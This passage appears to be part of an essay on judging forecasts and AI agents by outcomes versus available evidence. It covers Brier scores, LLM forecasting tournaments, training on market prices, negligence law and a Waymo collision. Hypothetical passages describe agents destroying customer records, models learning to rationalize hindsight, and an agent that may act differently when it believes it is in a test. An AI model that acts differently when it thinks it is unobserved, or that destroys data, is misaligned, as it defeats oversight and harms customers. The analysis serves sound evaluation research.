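If the true probability is p, the average score for stating f is

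p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast. The second is zero only when f equals p, so honest forecasts have the best average score. The squaring is essential because if the score were the plain gap between f and the result, someone who thought an event 70% likely would get a better average by claiming to be certain (0.30) than by saying 70% (0.42).

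Now take two forecasters and an event whose true probability is 0.7.

| Result | Score for saying 0.7 | Score for saying 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70% of the time) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Event doesn't happen (30%) | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.25 |

On average, the overconfident forecaster does no better than someone who always says 50%, but has a 70% chance of beating the honest forecaster on any single question.

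### From 81 questions to more than a thousand

The gap between the two forecasters' scores averages 0.04 per question, but it is −0.08 when the event happens and +0.32 when it doesn't, so its standard deviation is about 0.18. After ten such questions, the overconfident forecaster still has a 15% chance of being ahead and a 23% chance of being tied.

Researchers usually want a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors before they call it real, because chance alone would produce one that large only about one time in twenty. The number of independent questions at which the average gap reaches that threshold is

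n = 1.96² × 4p(1 − p) / (f − p)².

For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.7, this gives 81 questions. With that many, the measured gap has only about an even chance of passing the threshold, because it will fall below its average half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 165 questions.

Smaller errors take many more questions to detect. A forecaster who says 0.75 instead of 0.7 is off by 5 points rather than 20, and the formula gives about 1,290 questions. An error a quarter the size takes sixteen times as many questions.

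### Comparing forecasters in tournaments

Forecasting tournaments ask many questions and compare forecasters on the same ones. Lee and colleagues describe two that include AI systems. ForecastBench used 200 questions for its comparison with humans. The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems on about 300 questions, then tests a combination of the best systems against a group of about ten expert forecasters on about 100 questions. By the formula above, 100 questions are enough to detect that a forecaster is habitually off by 20 points, but not by 5.

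Lee and colleagues report that later analyses found some studies had used too few questions to support the claim, made by several groups in 2024, that language models had nearly matched the best human forecasters. Some models had also been tested on events covered in their training data, and some had found the answers through web searches.

Scores from different sets of questions are hardly comparable, because the p(1 − p) part of the Brier score depends on the question. A perfect forecaster averages 0.09 on events that are 90% likely and 0.25 on coin flips. In ForecastBench's tests in the summer of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.256 for the newer Claude Opus 4.5. It kept only questions from the betting site Polymarket priced between 10% and 90%, which removed the easy ones, and the models couldn't see the price.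 The higher score therefore doesn't mean Claude got worse at forecasting.

They gave every model the same search tools and filtered out information published after each question's cutoff date. One of the models was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which they had trained on the results of 2,113 earlier questions. They also scored the models separately on 104 questions where the price was between 30% and 70%.

| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 uncertain questions |
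|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.295 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.316 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.319 |

Afifi and colleagues rightly call the trained model's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 a near-tie, since a gap of 0.002 on 265 questions is far too small to separate the two. They also present the trained model as having beaten every frontier model they tested, which is a less accurate description because none of the models scored better than a forecaster who always says 50%.

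An earlier test suggests roughly how many questions would be needed. On 1,265 Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues' best model beat OpenAI's o1 by 0.011, which was statistically significant at the 5% level, but another version's lead of 0.010 was not. If the scores in the newer test scatter about as widely, confirming a gap of 0.002 would take tens of thousands of questions.

Turtel and colleagues could detect a gap of 0.011 only because their model and o1 answered the same questions. Alone, their model's score of 0.190 had a 95% interval from 0.178 to 0.203, which includes o1's score of 0.202. Much of that uncertainty came from luck in the questions, which affected both models, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes much of it.

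The results of different questions can also depend on the same chance event. In Afifi and colleagues' training set, 40% of the questions were about politics and 34% about cryptocurrency and finance, and one fall in the price of bitcoin could settle several questions at once. If 265 questions came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results in each group, they would provide as much information as 265 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 88 independent questions.

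Betting profits are an even less reliable guide to skill. Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share on every question, and their model made $52 while o1 made $39. If the two models had taken opposite sides on a fifth of the questions, at prices near 50 cents, luck alone would typically have moved the $13 gap between them by about $16. Profit also depends on how a forecaster bets, so the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting forecast scores separately from returns.

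### Whether the winners keep winning

The winner of a large tournament is usually lucky as well as good. If 100 forecasters were all equally skilled, the best score would still be about 2.5 standard errors better than the average. A second round helps separate skill from luck. With equal skill, only about one of the first round's top ten would finish in the top ten again. If six or seven did, skill would be the better explanation.

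In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) report rankings that didn't last. They tested models on forecasting the returns of large American companies' shares, with decision dates in three successive periods from May 2025 to June 2026. A forecast in the wrong direction scored 0, and one in the right direction scored up to 100, depending on how close its size was to the actual move. They also scored a momentum rule, which assumes that a share will keep moving in the same direction.

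| Forecaster | All three periods | Last period |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 52.4 | 28.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Momentum rule | 42.0 | 42.5 |

The order in the last period is the reverse of the overall order. The last period had only 130 tasks, so luck may explain some of this, but luck alone wouldn't readily explain why all three models got much worse while the momentum rule stayed level. The models came out after testing began, so they may have learned about some of the earlier price movements in training. A second round on newer events can therefore help show whether earlier results came from leaked answers, as well as whether they came from luck.

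Guo and colleagues ran every model three times on the same tasks and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but not the effect of luck in the market, because all three runs were scored against the same share price movements.

They also chose the tasks partly by outcome, keeping a task only if the evidence available on the decision date supported the move that followed. This removed many cases where a sensible forecast turned out wrong. In the last period, the momentum rule scored 42.5 on the tasks they kept and 28.3 on all 412 candidates. Their best trained model scored 54.7 on the selected tasks from all three periods, but only 35.2 on all the candidates from the last period. That still beat the momentum rule, but their smaller trained model, at 25.9, did not.

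### Market prices as a substitute for results

Developers can train a forecasting model by rewarding forecasts that are close to what happened or close to the market price at the time of the forecast. The price combines many traders' estimates of the event's probability, so rewarding closeness to it scores the forecast by the information available. With this reward, a forecast of 0.7 scores the same whether or not the event happens.

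Lee and colleagues use a simple model to compare these rewards. In their example, someone asks in December 2023 whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by June 2024. Early tests in February will go either well or badly, and the flight's result will follow in March. The true probability in December, which they call the hidden probability, is

hidden probability = (1 − π) × α + π × β,

where π is the chance that the tests go well, β is the chance of a successful flight if they do, and α is the chance if they don't. With made-up values of π = 0.6, β = 0.9 and α = 0.4, the hidden probability is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.7.

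Lee and colleagues then simulate many similar events and check whether the average result or the average December price is closer to the hidden probability. When that probability is 0.7, a single result is off by at least 0.3, because it is either 0 or 1, while a December price of 0.75 is off by only 0.05. As the number of events grows, the average result approaches 0.7, but any mistake that traders share remains in the average price.

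Results become more accurate than prices after fewer similar events when that shared mistake is larger. If the hidden probability is 0.7, the number of events needed is about 0.21 divided by the square of the mistake.

| Traders' shared mistake | Similar events needed before results are more accurate |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 21 |
| 5 points | 84 |
| 2 points | 525 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that betting market prices are the better training signal when there are few similar cases, and that results are better when there are many. American presidential elections take place every four years, so 84 of them would take more than three centuries. An export tool can produce 84 results in an afternoon, and there is no betting market on exports to provide prices.

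A price from partway through can be a better measure than either an earlier price or the final result. Suppose traders in December think the early tests have an 80% chance of going well, when the true chance is 60%. The December price is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.8, which is 10 points too high. By February, traders know how the tests went. If they judge the rest correctly, the price is 0.9 after good tests and 0.4 after bad ones, which averages 0.7 over many events. February prices also vary less than results, so they need only about 29% as many events for the same precision. The advantage disappears if the traders misjudge what happens after the tests.

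The model makes the choice clear, but developers can't use it to work out when to switch in practice. It averages repeated versions of one event, while a language model learns from thousands of different questions at once. Nobody knows how much training on a question about a Senate race helps with one about a cup final, so "few similar cases" has no precise meaning in training.

Using both signals also helps because a model trained only to match prices can't easily become more accurate than the market, and prices are unreliable in markets with few traders. Lee and colleagues describe a method from 2024 that accepts any forecast from the market price up to 15 percentage points towards the actual result. If the price is 60%, the method accepts forecasts from 60% to 75% when the event happens, and from 45% to 60% when it doesn't. A forecast of 60% is acceptable either way, so one surprising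 result doesn't train the model to abandon it.

### What the training studies found

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) reports that models learn better from prices in high-volume markets than from results. Levy also suggests that earlier attempts failed to beat larger models mainly because they trained on results, which are partly due to chance. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model that Turtel and colleagues trained on results slightly outperformed o1.

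Both signals can improve a model. Turtel and colleagues' model started with a Brier score of 0.215. Training on the results of 10,000 questions reduced it to 0.199, and adding computer-generated questions and combining several answers reduced it to 0.190. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.089 to 0.062. Polymarket's prices did better on both measures, which is a good reason to train on them where they exist.

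In the experiment by Afifi and colleagues, training on results reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also learned to search less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8, and to submit a forecast nearly every time instead of 79% of the time. When models could see the market price, all of their Brier scores moved close to the market's score of 0.189. Hiding the price made the frontier models' scores worse by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than any training effect the researchers measured.

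Xu and colleagues write that rewards based on results and rewards based on prices "trade variance for bias". A result is authoritative but noisy, and it gives little sign of which search or reasoning step helped. Prices can provide more frequent feedback, but they also reflect herding, thin trading and traders' mistakes. Developers can reduce noise by adding questions, but they can't remove a shared mistake that way.

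Another danger in training on results is that the score may not reward honest expectations. A good estimate of a share's expected return should usually be smaller than its actual move, because the actual move includes luck. Yet Guo and colleagues considered it a weakness that the models in their experiment predicted much smaller moves than those that occurred. The frontier models' predictions were typically about 40% of the size of the actual move.

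A share with a 55% chance of rising 5% and a 45% chance of falling 5% has an expected return of 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5%. Under Guo and colleagues' formula, a forecast of +0.5% scores 18 when the share rises and 0 when it falls, for an average of 10. A forecast of +5% averages 55. Training on this score therefore teaches a model to predict the size of a typical move, including the part due to luck. About 80% of the improvement from training came from predicting sizes closer to the actual ones, and the rest came from getting the direction right more often. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect forecasts of larger moves rather than a better understanding of the shares.

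### Reasoning that fits the result

Xu and colleagues also warn that training on single results can teach a model to rationalize. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability to an event that the evidence made only 60% likely, and supports it with a weak argument. If the event happens, training makes the model more likely to repeat both the overconfidence and the weak argument. The model may learn to explain what happened instead of reasoning from the evidence available beforehand.

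Averaging scores over many questions partly protects against rewarding weak reasoning that happened to be right. A model that forecasts 95% on weak arguments will be wrong on other questions, and the large penalties for those misses will outweigh the small rewards for its correct forecasts. This works only if the model sees many new questions instead of repeating old ones. Lee and colleagues warn that repeated training on results can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which they consider a likely sign that the model isn't reasoning properly.

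One of Guo and colleagues' experiments gives some indirect evidence about rationalizing. Before reinforcement learning, they had a teacher model write example investigations for their own models to imitate. The teacher knew how each share had moved, and 11.6% of its 4,420 examples contained information from after the decision date. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on all the examples scored 38.1 on a validation test. It scored 42.4 when the researchers first removed the examples containing later information and another 6.3% with unreasonable forecasting. When the teacher didn't know the results and the researchers kept only its correct forecasts, the score was 39.6. Knowing the results therefore helped the teacher write useful examples, but only after the researchers removed the ones that relied on hindsight.

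One remedy might be to group similar situations and reward the model for matching how often the event happened across the group. With a true probability of 0.7, a single result is typically off by 0.46, while the frequency among 20 independent cases is typically off by 0.10. Xu and colleagues cite research by Sadanand Singh and others (2026) that found such rewards safer than rewards based on single results. They add that small groups still leave noise. Someone also has to decide which situations are similar, and a bad grouping would introduce errors that more data can't fix.

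### Rare disasters

Results are least useful when the main concern is a rare event. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a customer's records on each run, the chance of n runs without an incident is 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 2,995 runs. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 independent runs without an incident to rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

After n runs without an incident, the highest risk still plausible at this level of confidence is about 3/n. After a thousand clean runs, that is about 1 in 330. Ruling out a risk as high as the shortcut's 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster would take about 30,000 clean runs. If one incident occurs, ruling out a 1 in 1,000 risk takes about 4,740 runs instead of 3,000.

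Comparing two agents takes even longer. If one destroys records once in 1,000 runs and the other once in 2,000, each agent would need about 23,000 runs before the expected gap reached 1.96 standard errors. Many developers would release a new version of the agent before then, and results from the old version may not apply to the new one.

These figures also assume that the test runs resemble real use. Three thousand successful exports of the same small file over a stable connection don't rule out a failure that happens only with large files or during a network outage.

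A disaster is much stronger evidence than a clean record. Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. A thousand clean runs multiply the odds in favor of the lower figure by only about 2.7. A disaster on the next run multiplies the odds in favor of the higher figure by 1,000, so dismissing it as bad luck would be a mistake. But an evaluator who waits for a disaster learns about the danger only after a customer has lost the records.

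The Brier score is little help with such small probabilities. If an event has a true probability of 0.001, a forecaster who calls it impossible does worse than one who gives the true probability by an average of only 0.000001. Under the formula used earlier, telling the two apart takes about 15,000 questions. The logarithmic score grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, so a forecaster who called an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which describes a method for training models on real events, uses a reward based on this score. But both scores penalize the mistake only if the event happens, and an event with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of not happening in 1,000 tries.

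### Near misses

In a near miss, something dangerous happens and luck prevents the harm. A score based only on whether the export worked treats a near miss as an ordinary success.

People often do the same. Most respondents in Cushman's survey wanted no punishment for driving over a pile of leaves when no children were inside, and about a third of those who responded to the dice in his first game considered only the result. These studies show how easily feedback can miss a bad choice when the result is harmless. They were about blame and punishment, so they don't directly show that people underestimate a danger after a lucky escape.

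Language models may avoid this mistake when they are shown the odds, as they did after lucky successes in Nakayashiki's experiment. But a developer worried about a rare disaster usually has no log that shows the odds.

Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than disasters. Suppose an agent deletes the original records before checking the copy in 1 of every 50 runs, and 1 copy in 20 is corrupt. If the two are unrelated, the agent destroys a customer's records in 1 of every 1,000 runs. In 1,000 runs, an evaluator who looks only at lost records will probably find one case or none, while one who counts early deletions can expect about 20. The evaluator could then test a few hundred copies separately to see roughly how often they are corrupt, and multiply the two rates to estimate the risk without waiting for thousands of runs.

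The evaluator can also use that estimate to score each run. If losing the records counts as −1,000, every early deletion has an expected score of 0.05 × −1,000 = −50, whether or not the copy turned out to be corrupt. Giving each early deletion that score produces the same average feedback as penalizing only actual losses, but the agent receives about 20 penalties in 1,000 runs instead of perhaps one. Adjusting poker results for the cards uses the same idea.

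This works only if the agent's record includes the time of each deletion and somebody realizes that the order of the steps matters. If nobody has thought of the danger, an early deletion looks like any other step in a successful run, and the evaluator also leaves the risk out of the expected value estimate.

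## What the system should have known

An agent that deletes the original records before checking the copy may have no idea that one copy in 20 is corrupt. One evaluator might excuse the deletion because the agent didn't know about the danger, and another might call it reckless because the agent should have known. Both are judging by the information available. They disagree about which information that is, and an evaluator could reasonably count any of these:

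- what the system had when it acted
- what it could have found out at reasonable cost
- what a competent agent in its place would have known

Parfit's evidence-relative standard leaves this choice open, because evidence can be "available" in each of these ways.

Suppose tool A is down one morning. The export agent has read the log, seen the 90% success rate and picked A. Whether it chose badly depends on the standard we judge it by and on where it could have learned about the outage.

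| Where the warning was | Counting what it had | Counting what it could cheaply find out | Counting what a competent agent would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log it read | Bad choice | Bad choice | Bad choice |
| On a status page that competent agents check | Good choice | Bad choice | Bad choice |
| In an old support thread that few would think to search | Good choice | Bad choice | Good choice |
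| In common knowledge of the trade, but nowhere this agent could look | Good choice | Good choice | Bad choice |
| Nowhere | Good choice | Good choice | Good choice |

An evaluator who knows about the support thread can easily expect too much of the agent. Finding the thread would have taken one ten-second search, but the agent didn't know which search to run. If 500 other searches looked equally promising that morning, running them all would have taken about 83 minutes. The fair measure is the time the agent would have needed without knowing where the answer was, which hindsight bias makes easy to forget.

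Judging an agent by what a competent agent would have known is a sensible way to decide whether it should be doing exports at all. But it can seem harsh, since it means faulting the agent for lacking knowledge that it had no way to get. In that case, the developers who gave it the job are at least partly to blame for the bad choice.

### Why counting only what it had rewards ignorance

We can't accuse an agent of ignoring a status page it has never looked at. Suppose the page is always right and A fails only because of outages. A careful agent checks the page before every export. When A is down, the agent switches to B 95% of the time and uses A by mistake the other 5%. It completes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 95.7% of exports. A second agent never opens the page, always uses A and completes 90%.

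Suppose the evaluator marks each agent down by the gap between its choice and the best choice given the information it had. The ignorant agent never loses marks. The careful agent loses 0.6 each time it reads that A is down and uses A anyway, an average of 0.003 per export. The evaluator therefore ranks the ignorant agent first, even though that agent fails more than twice as often. Training on these marks would teach an agent to stop reading status pages.

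Scoring the expected value of each choice, instead of the gap, ranks the agents correctly over many exports, with the careful agent averaging 0.957 and the ignorant agent 0.9. It can still rank them wrongly when the evaluator compares them on the same morning. If A is down, the careful agent switches to B and scores 0.6, while the ignorant agent picks A and scores 0.9.

### What the law expects people to know

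Courts faced this problem long before AI. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer stacked hay near his neighbor's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and burned down the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment, and shouldn't suffer for not being more intelligent. The court rejected this argument and judged him by what a person of ordinary prudence would have done.

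The basic test for negligence is still what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen and done, whatever the defendant thought. Courts expect more of people with special training, so they compare a surgeon with a competent surgeon.

A reasonable person may also have to find things out. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio to pick up the storm warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An evaluator who follows Hand wouldn't excuse an export agent for skipping the status page just because most other agents skip it.

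Hand gave the best-known account of how much care is enough in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbor with nobody on board to save it. He held that failing to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. The precaution can be an inquiry, such as a test call or a look at the weather forecast. Hand later admitted that judges can seldom put real numbers on these quantities.

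Under strict liability, a company that uses explosives generally has to pay for the damage they do, even if it took every sensible precaution. This is the legal counterpart of scoring results, and it has the same advantage. The company pays P × L on average, so it gains by taking any precaution that costs less, and the court never has to estimate B or P. The company also has a reason to consider whether to use explosives at all, which a court might never consider in a negligence case about a particular blast.

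Strict liability decides only who pays for the harm, not whether whoever pays made a bad decision.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., just after dropping off a passenger in front of the school, the empty car turned left and drove north at 17 mph. Five cars were waiting in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV, into the Waymo car's path.

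Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed, so one at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

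The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency wants to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those conditions.

Waymo's comparison begins when the girl appears, but NHTSA is asking how the car drove before that. The car may have reacted very well to a danger that it should have approached more slowly.

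### What the attentive driver inherits

KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported the 14 mph claim in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026). The article linked the words "peer-reviewed model" to an older page on Waymo's website, *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), which introduces an imaginary driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON never gets tired, drunk or distracted, so it is better than any real person.

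The model must specify when NIEON notices a danger. Older experiments timed people's responses to a clear signal, such as a brake light, but traffic often provides no such signal. Waymo's model measures response time from when something violates the driver's expectations. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the driver as gradually accumulating surprising evidence that a response is needed. The driver therefore responds sooner to a sudden event than to one that develops slowly.

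Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, compared Waymo's system with NIEON in 16 simulated conflicts based on real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In each one, the car had to respond to a sudden action by another road user. Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The difference of two collisions is small, but the estimated injury risk was lower with Waymo's system in every case.

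Scanlon and colleagues distinguish avoiding a conflict from avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun. NIEON measures only the second, because it "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the automated system it is compared with. If Waymo applied the model to Santa Monica in this way, the imaginary driver was also doing 17 mph when the girl appeared. The result would then not show whether an attentive person would have chosen that speed outside a school at drop-off time.

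This is a sensible design for testing reactions because it keeps everything else the same. The earlier stage matters too. In a previous study of the Chandler crashes, Waymo found that its system prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent maneuver, for example by slowing early to let another vehicle turn.

The 14 mph figure also depends on what the NIEON driver is assumed to expect. A driver who has just passed a crossing guard may be ready for a child to run out and so brake sooner than one who is surprised. In its account of the crash, Waymo doesn't say what expectations, response time or braking force it assumed. Peer reviewers assessed the general method years before the crash, so their approval doesn't cover this calculation.

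Waymo can also choose how strict the comparison is, and an objective standard is less reassuring when the company it applies to sets the level. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing NIEON's response time makes the test stricter or more lenient, and that Waymo uses different settings for conflicts with vehicles and with vulnerable road users. The company says it keeps making its targets stricter.

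### How much a slower approach might have helped

The published speeds allow a rough estimate. For a car that brakes with constant force,

(speed at impact)² = (speed before braking)² − k,

where k depends on how hard the car brakes and how much room it has. Waymo's figures give k = 17² − 6² = 253 for its car and k = 17² − 14² = 93 for the attentive driver. If both brake at 0.8 times the force of gravity, a hard stop on a dry road, the car's whole advantage comes from starting to brake about a quarter of a second earlier.

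If the car had approached at 15 mph, the limit in a school zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site, it would have stopped before reaching the girl, since 15² = 225 is less than 253. An attentive human approaching at 12 mph would have hit her at √(144 − 93) ≈ 7 mph, almost as slowly as Waymo's car did. Both drivers would do slightly better than calculated here, because a slower vehicle covers less ground before the brakes come on.

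These calculations use the company's rounded speeds and leave out the girl's own movement. NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give an impact speed. Still, the calculations show that a small difference in approach speed can matter about as much as a large difference in reactions. The comparison with NIEON doesn't credit either driver for approaching more slowly.

None of this proves that the car should have been going slower. It was going well under the 25 mph limit where it hit the girl. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that, in the police's preliminary view, she crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and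 that a faster car would have done much more harm.

The Hand formula offers one way to assess a slower approach. Driving 300 feet at 12 mph instead of 17 mph takes about five seconds longer. If that delays ten people whose time is worth $20 an hour, the burden is about 28 cents. If a serious injury to a child counts as a loss of $5 million, slowing down is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of such an injury by more than 0.28 / 5,000,000, or about 1 in 18 million, each time a car passes.

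That is a very low threshold. P may well exceed it on a street full of children at drop-off time, but may not on an empty street at midnight. The evaluator has to repeat the comparison for each further reduction in speed, or the formula would seem to require every car to crawl. P must be the probability before the girl appeared, based on how often children run out in such places. An evaluator who thinks only about this crash will probably set it too high.

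### A careful and competent driver

Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, proposes a broader comparison for driverless cars. Companies often point out that a crash was physically unavoidable by the time the danger appeared. Koopman replies that this can be unconvincing once we consider how "a careful and competent human driver" would have reacted to the risks of the situation. This is an objective standard, like the one in negligence law. It covers the car's whole approach to the school, and failing to recognize that a school is nearby doesn't excuse the car from meeting it.

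The car had plenty of clues, since it had just dropped off a passenger at the school. It is less clear how much of this information its software could use. NHTSA has asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, and how they detect and classify children and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. If the software didn't treat groups of children as a reason to slow down, an evaluator who counted only what the software had taken into account would find nothing wrong with the car's approach. Koopman's standard would count the omission as part of the problem.

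A human standard may be too low in other respects. Suppose the car can brake to under 6 mph before impact, where an attentive person would only slow to 14 mph. An update that slowed the car's reactions and raised its impact speed to 12 mph would still leave it better than the person, but much worse than before. One solution is to expect at least the caution of a competent human and the reactions of a competent machine, much as courts hold surgeons to the standard of other surgeons.

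The official inquiries haven't published an answer. In April, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) listed its investigation of the crash as ongoing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a later report about a separate inquiry, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the crash but gives no result.

### Claims that a system can't check

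A car can look for signs of a school, but a language model often has to rely on what people say about themselves. Suppose someone tells an AI assistant that she is a nurse and asks for the highest safe dose of a common medicine. The assistant can't check her license, but it can consider the people likely to send such a message and which answer would do the most good across all of them.

Suppose that out of 1,000 people who make this request, 980 have a harmless reason and 20 would use the answer to hurt someone. If the answer is worth 1 to each honest person and each misuse does harm worth 30, answering has a total value of 980 − 600 = +380. The assistant should answer, and it was right to do so even if this particular person was lying. If the request were more dangerous, with a harm of 500 per misuse, the total would be 980 − 10,000 = −9,020, and the assistant should refuse even though 98%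 of the people asking are honest.

The assistant can't check her license, but it should still use the evidence it has. If she wrote earlier in the conversation that she no longer wanted to live, the relevant group is people who have sent both messages, and a much larger share of them are in danger. If she is using hospital software that only staff can open, her claim is much more believable. A competent assistant would notice either fact, so an evaluator should take it into account whether or not the assistant did.

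The assistant's own policy can also change the odds. Once people learn that claiming to be a nurse gets them an answer, more people with bad intentions will claim to be one. If their number rises from 20 to 40 in every 1,000, the value of answering the first request falls from +380 to 960 − 1,200 = −240. Developers therefore have another reason to keep checking their estimates against results.

### Mistaking a real system for a test

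Developers also tell agents things that turn out to be false. Suppose a developer tells an agent it is working in a practice system with made-up records. But someone set up the test wrongly and connected the agent to a real customer's database. The agent deletes the records to save space, and the customer loses them.

If the evaluator counts only what the instructions said, the agent did nothing wrong. But suppose deleting the records is worth 1 in a practice system and −1,000 in a real one. Deleting them then has a positive expected value only if the chance that the system is real is below about 1 in 1,000. In many kinds of work, people make set-up mistakes more often than that, so the instructions alone may not justify enough confidence that this is a practice system. If the records also contain the names of real companies and new entries keep arriving, a competent agent would stop and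 ask. With even a 1% chance that the system is real, the expected loss from deleting is about 10, far more than the likely loss from pausing to ask a short question.

The developers are responsible for their own decision. They could have checked the connection before the test, probably with little effort. Their failure to do so may have been negligent whether or not the agent should have noticed, but it wouldn't excuse a failure by the agent.

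Judging by outcome can also excuse a bad decision. If an agent deletes records in a fully simulated system that it has every reason to think is real, nobody loses anything, so a score based on actual harm would show no problem. But given the agent's information, the choice was as bad as deleting a real customer's records. Simulations are useful because they let developers see such choices without anyone getting hurt.

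If the agent noticed that the records were fake, the deletion is weaker evidence about what it would do in real use. Developers can investigate this by removing the signs that the records are fake and running the test again. If the agent deletes the records just as often, its suspicion probably wasn't the reason.

If an evaluator excused every harmful action by an agent that believed it was in a test, training would favor agents that reach this belief easily, just as it favored agents that never opened the status page. The evaluator can avoid this by excusing the action only when a competent agent with the same evidence would also have been confident enough to take the risk.
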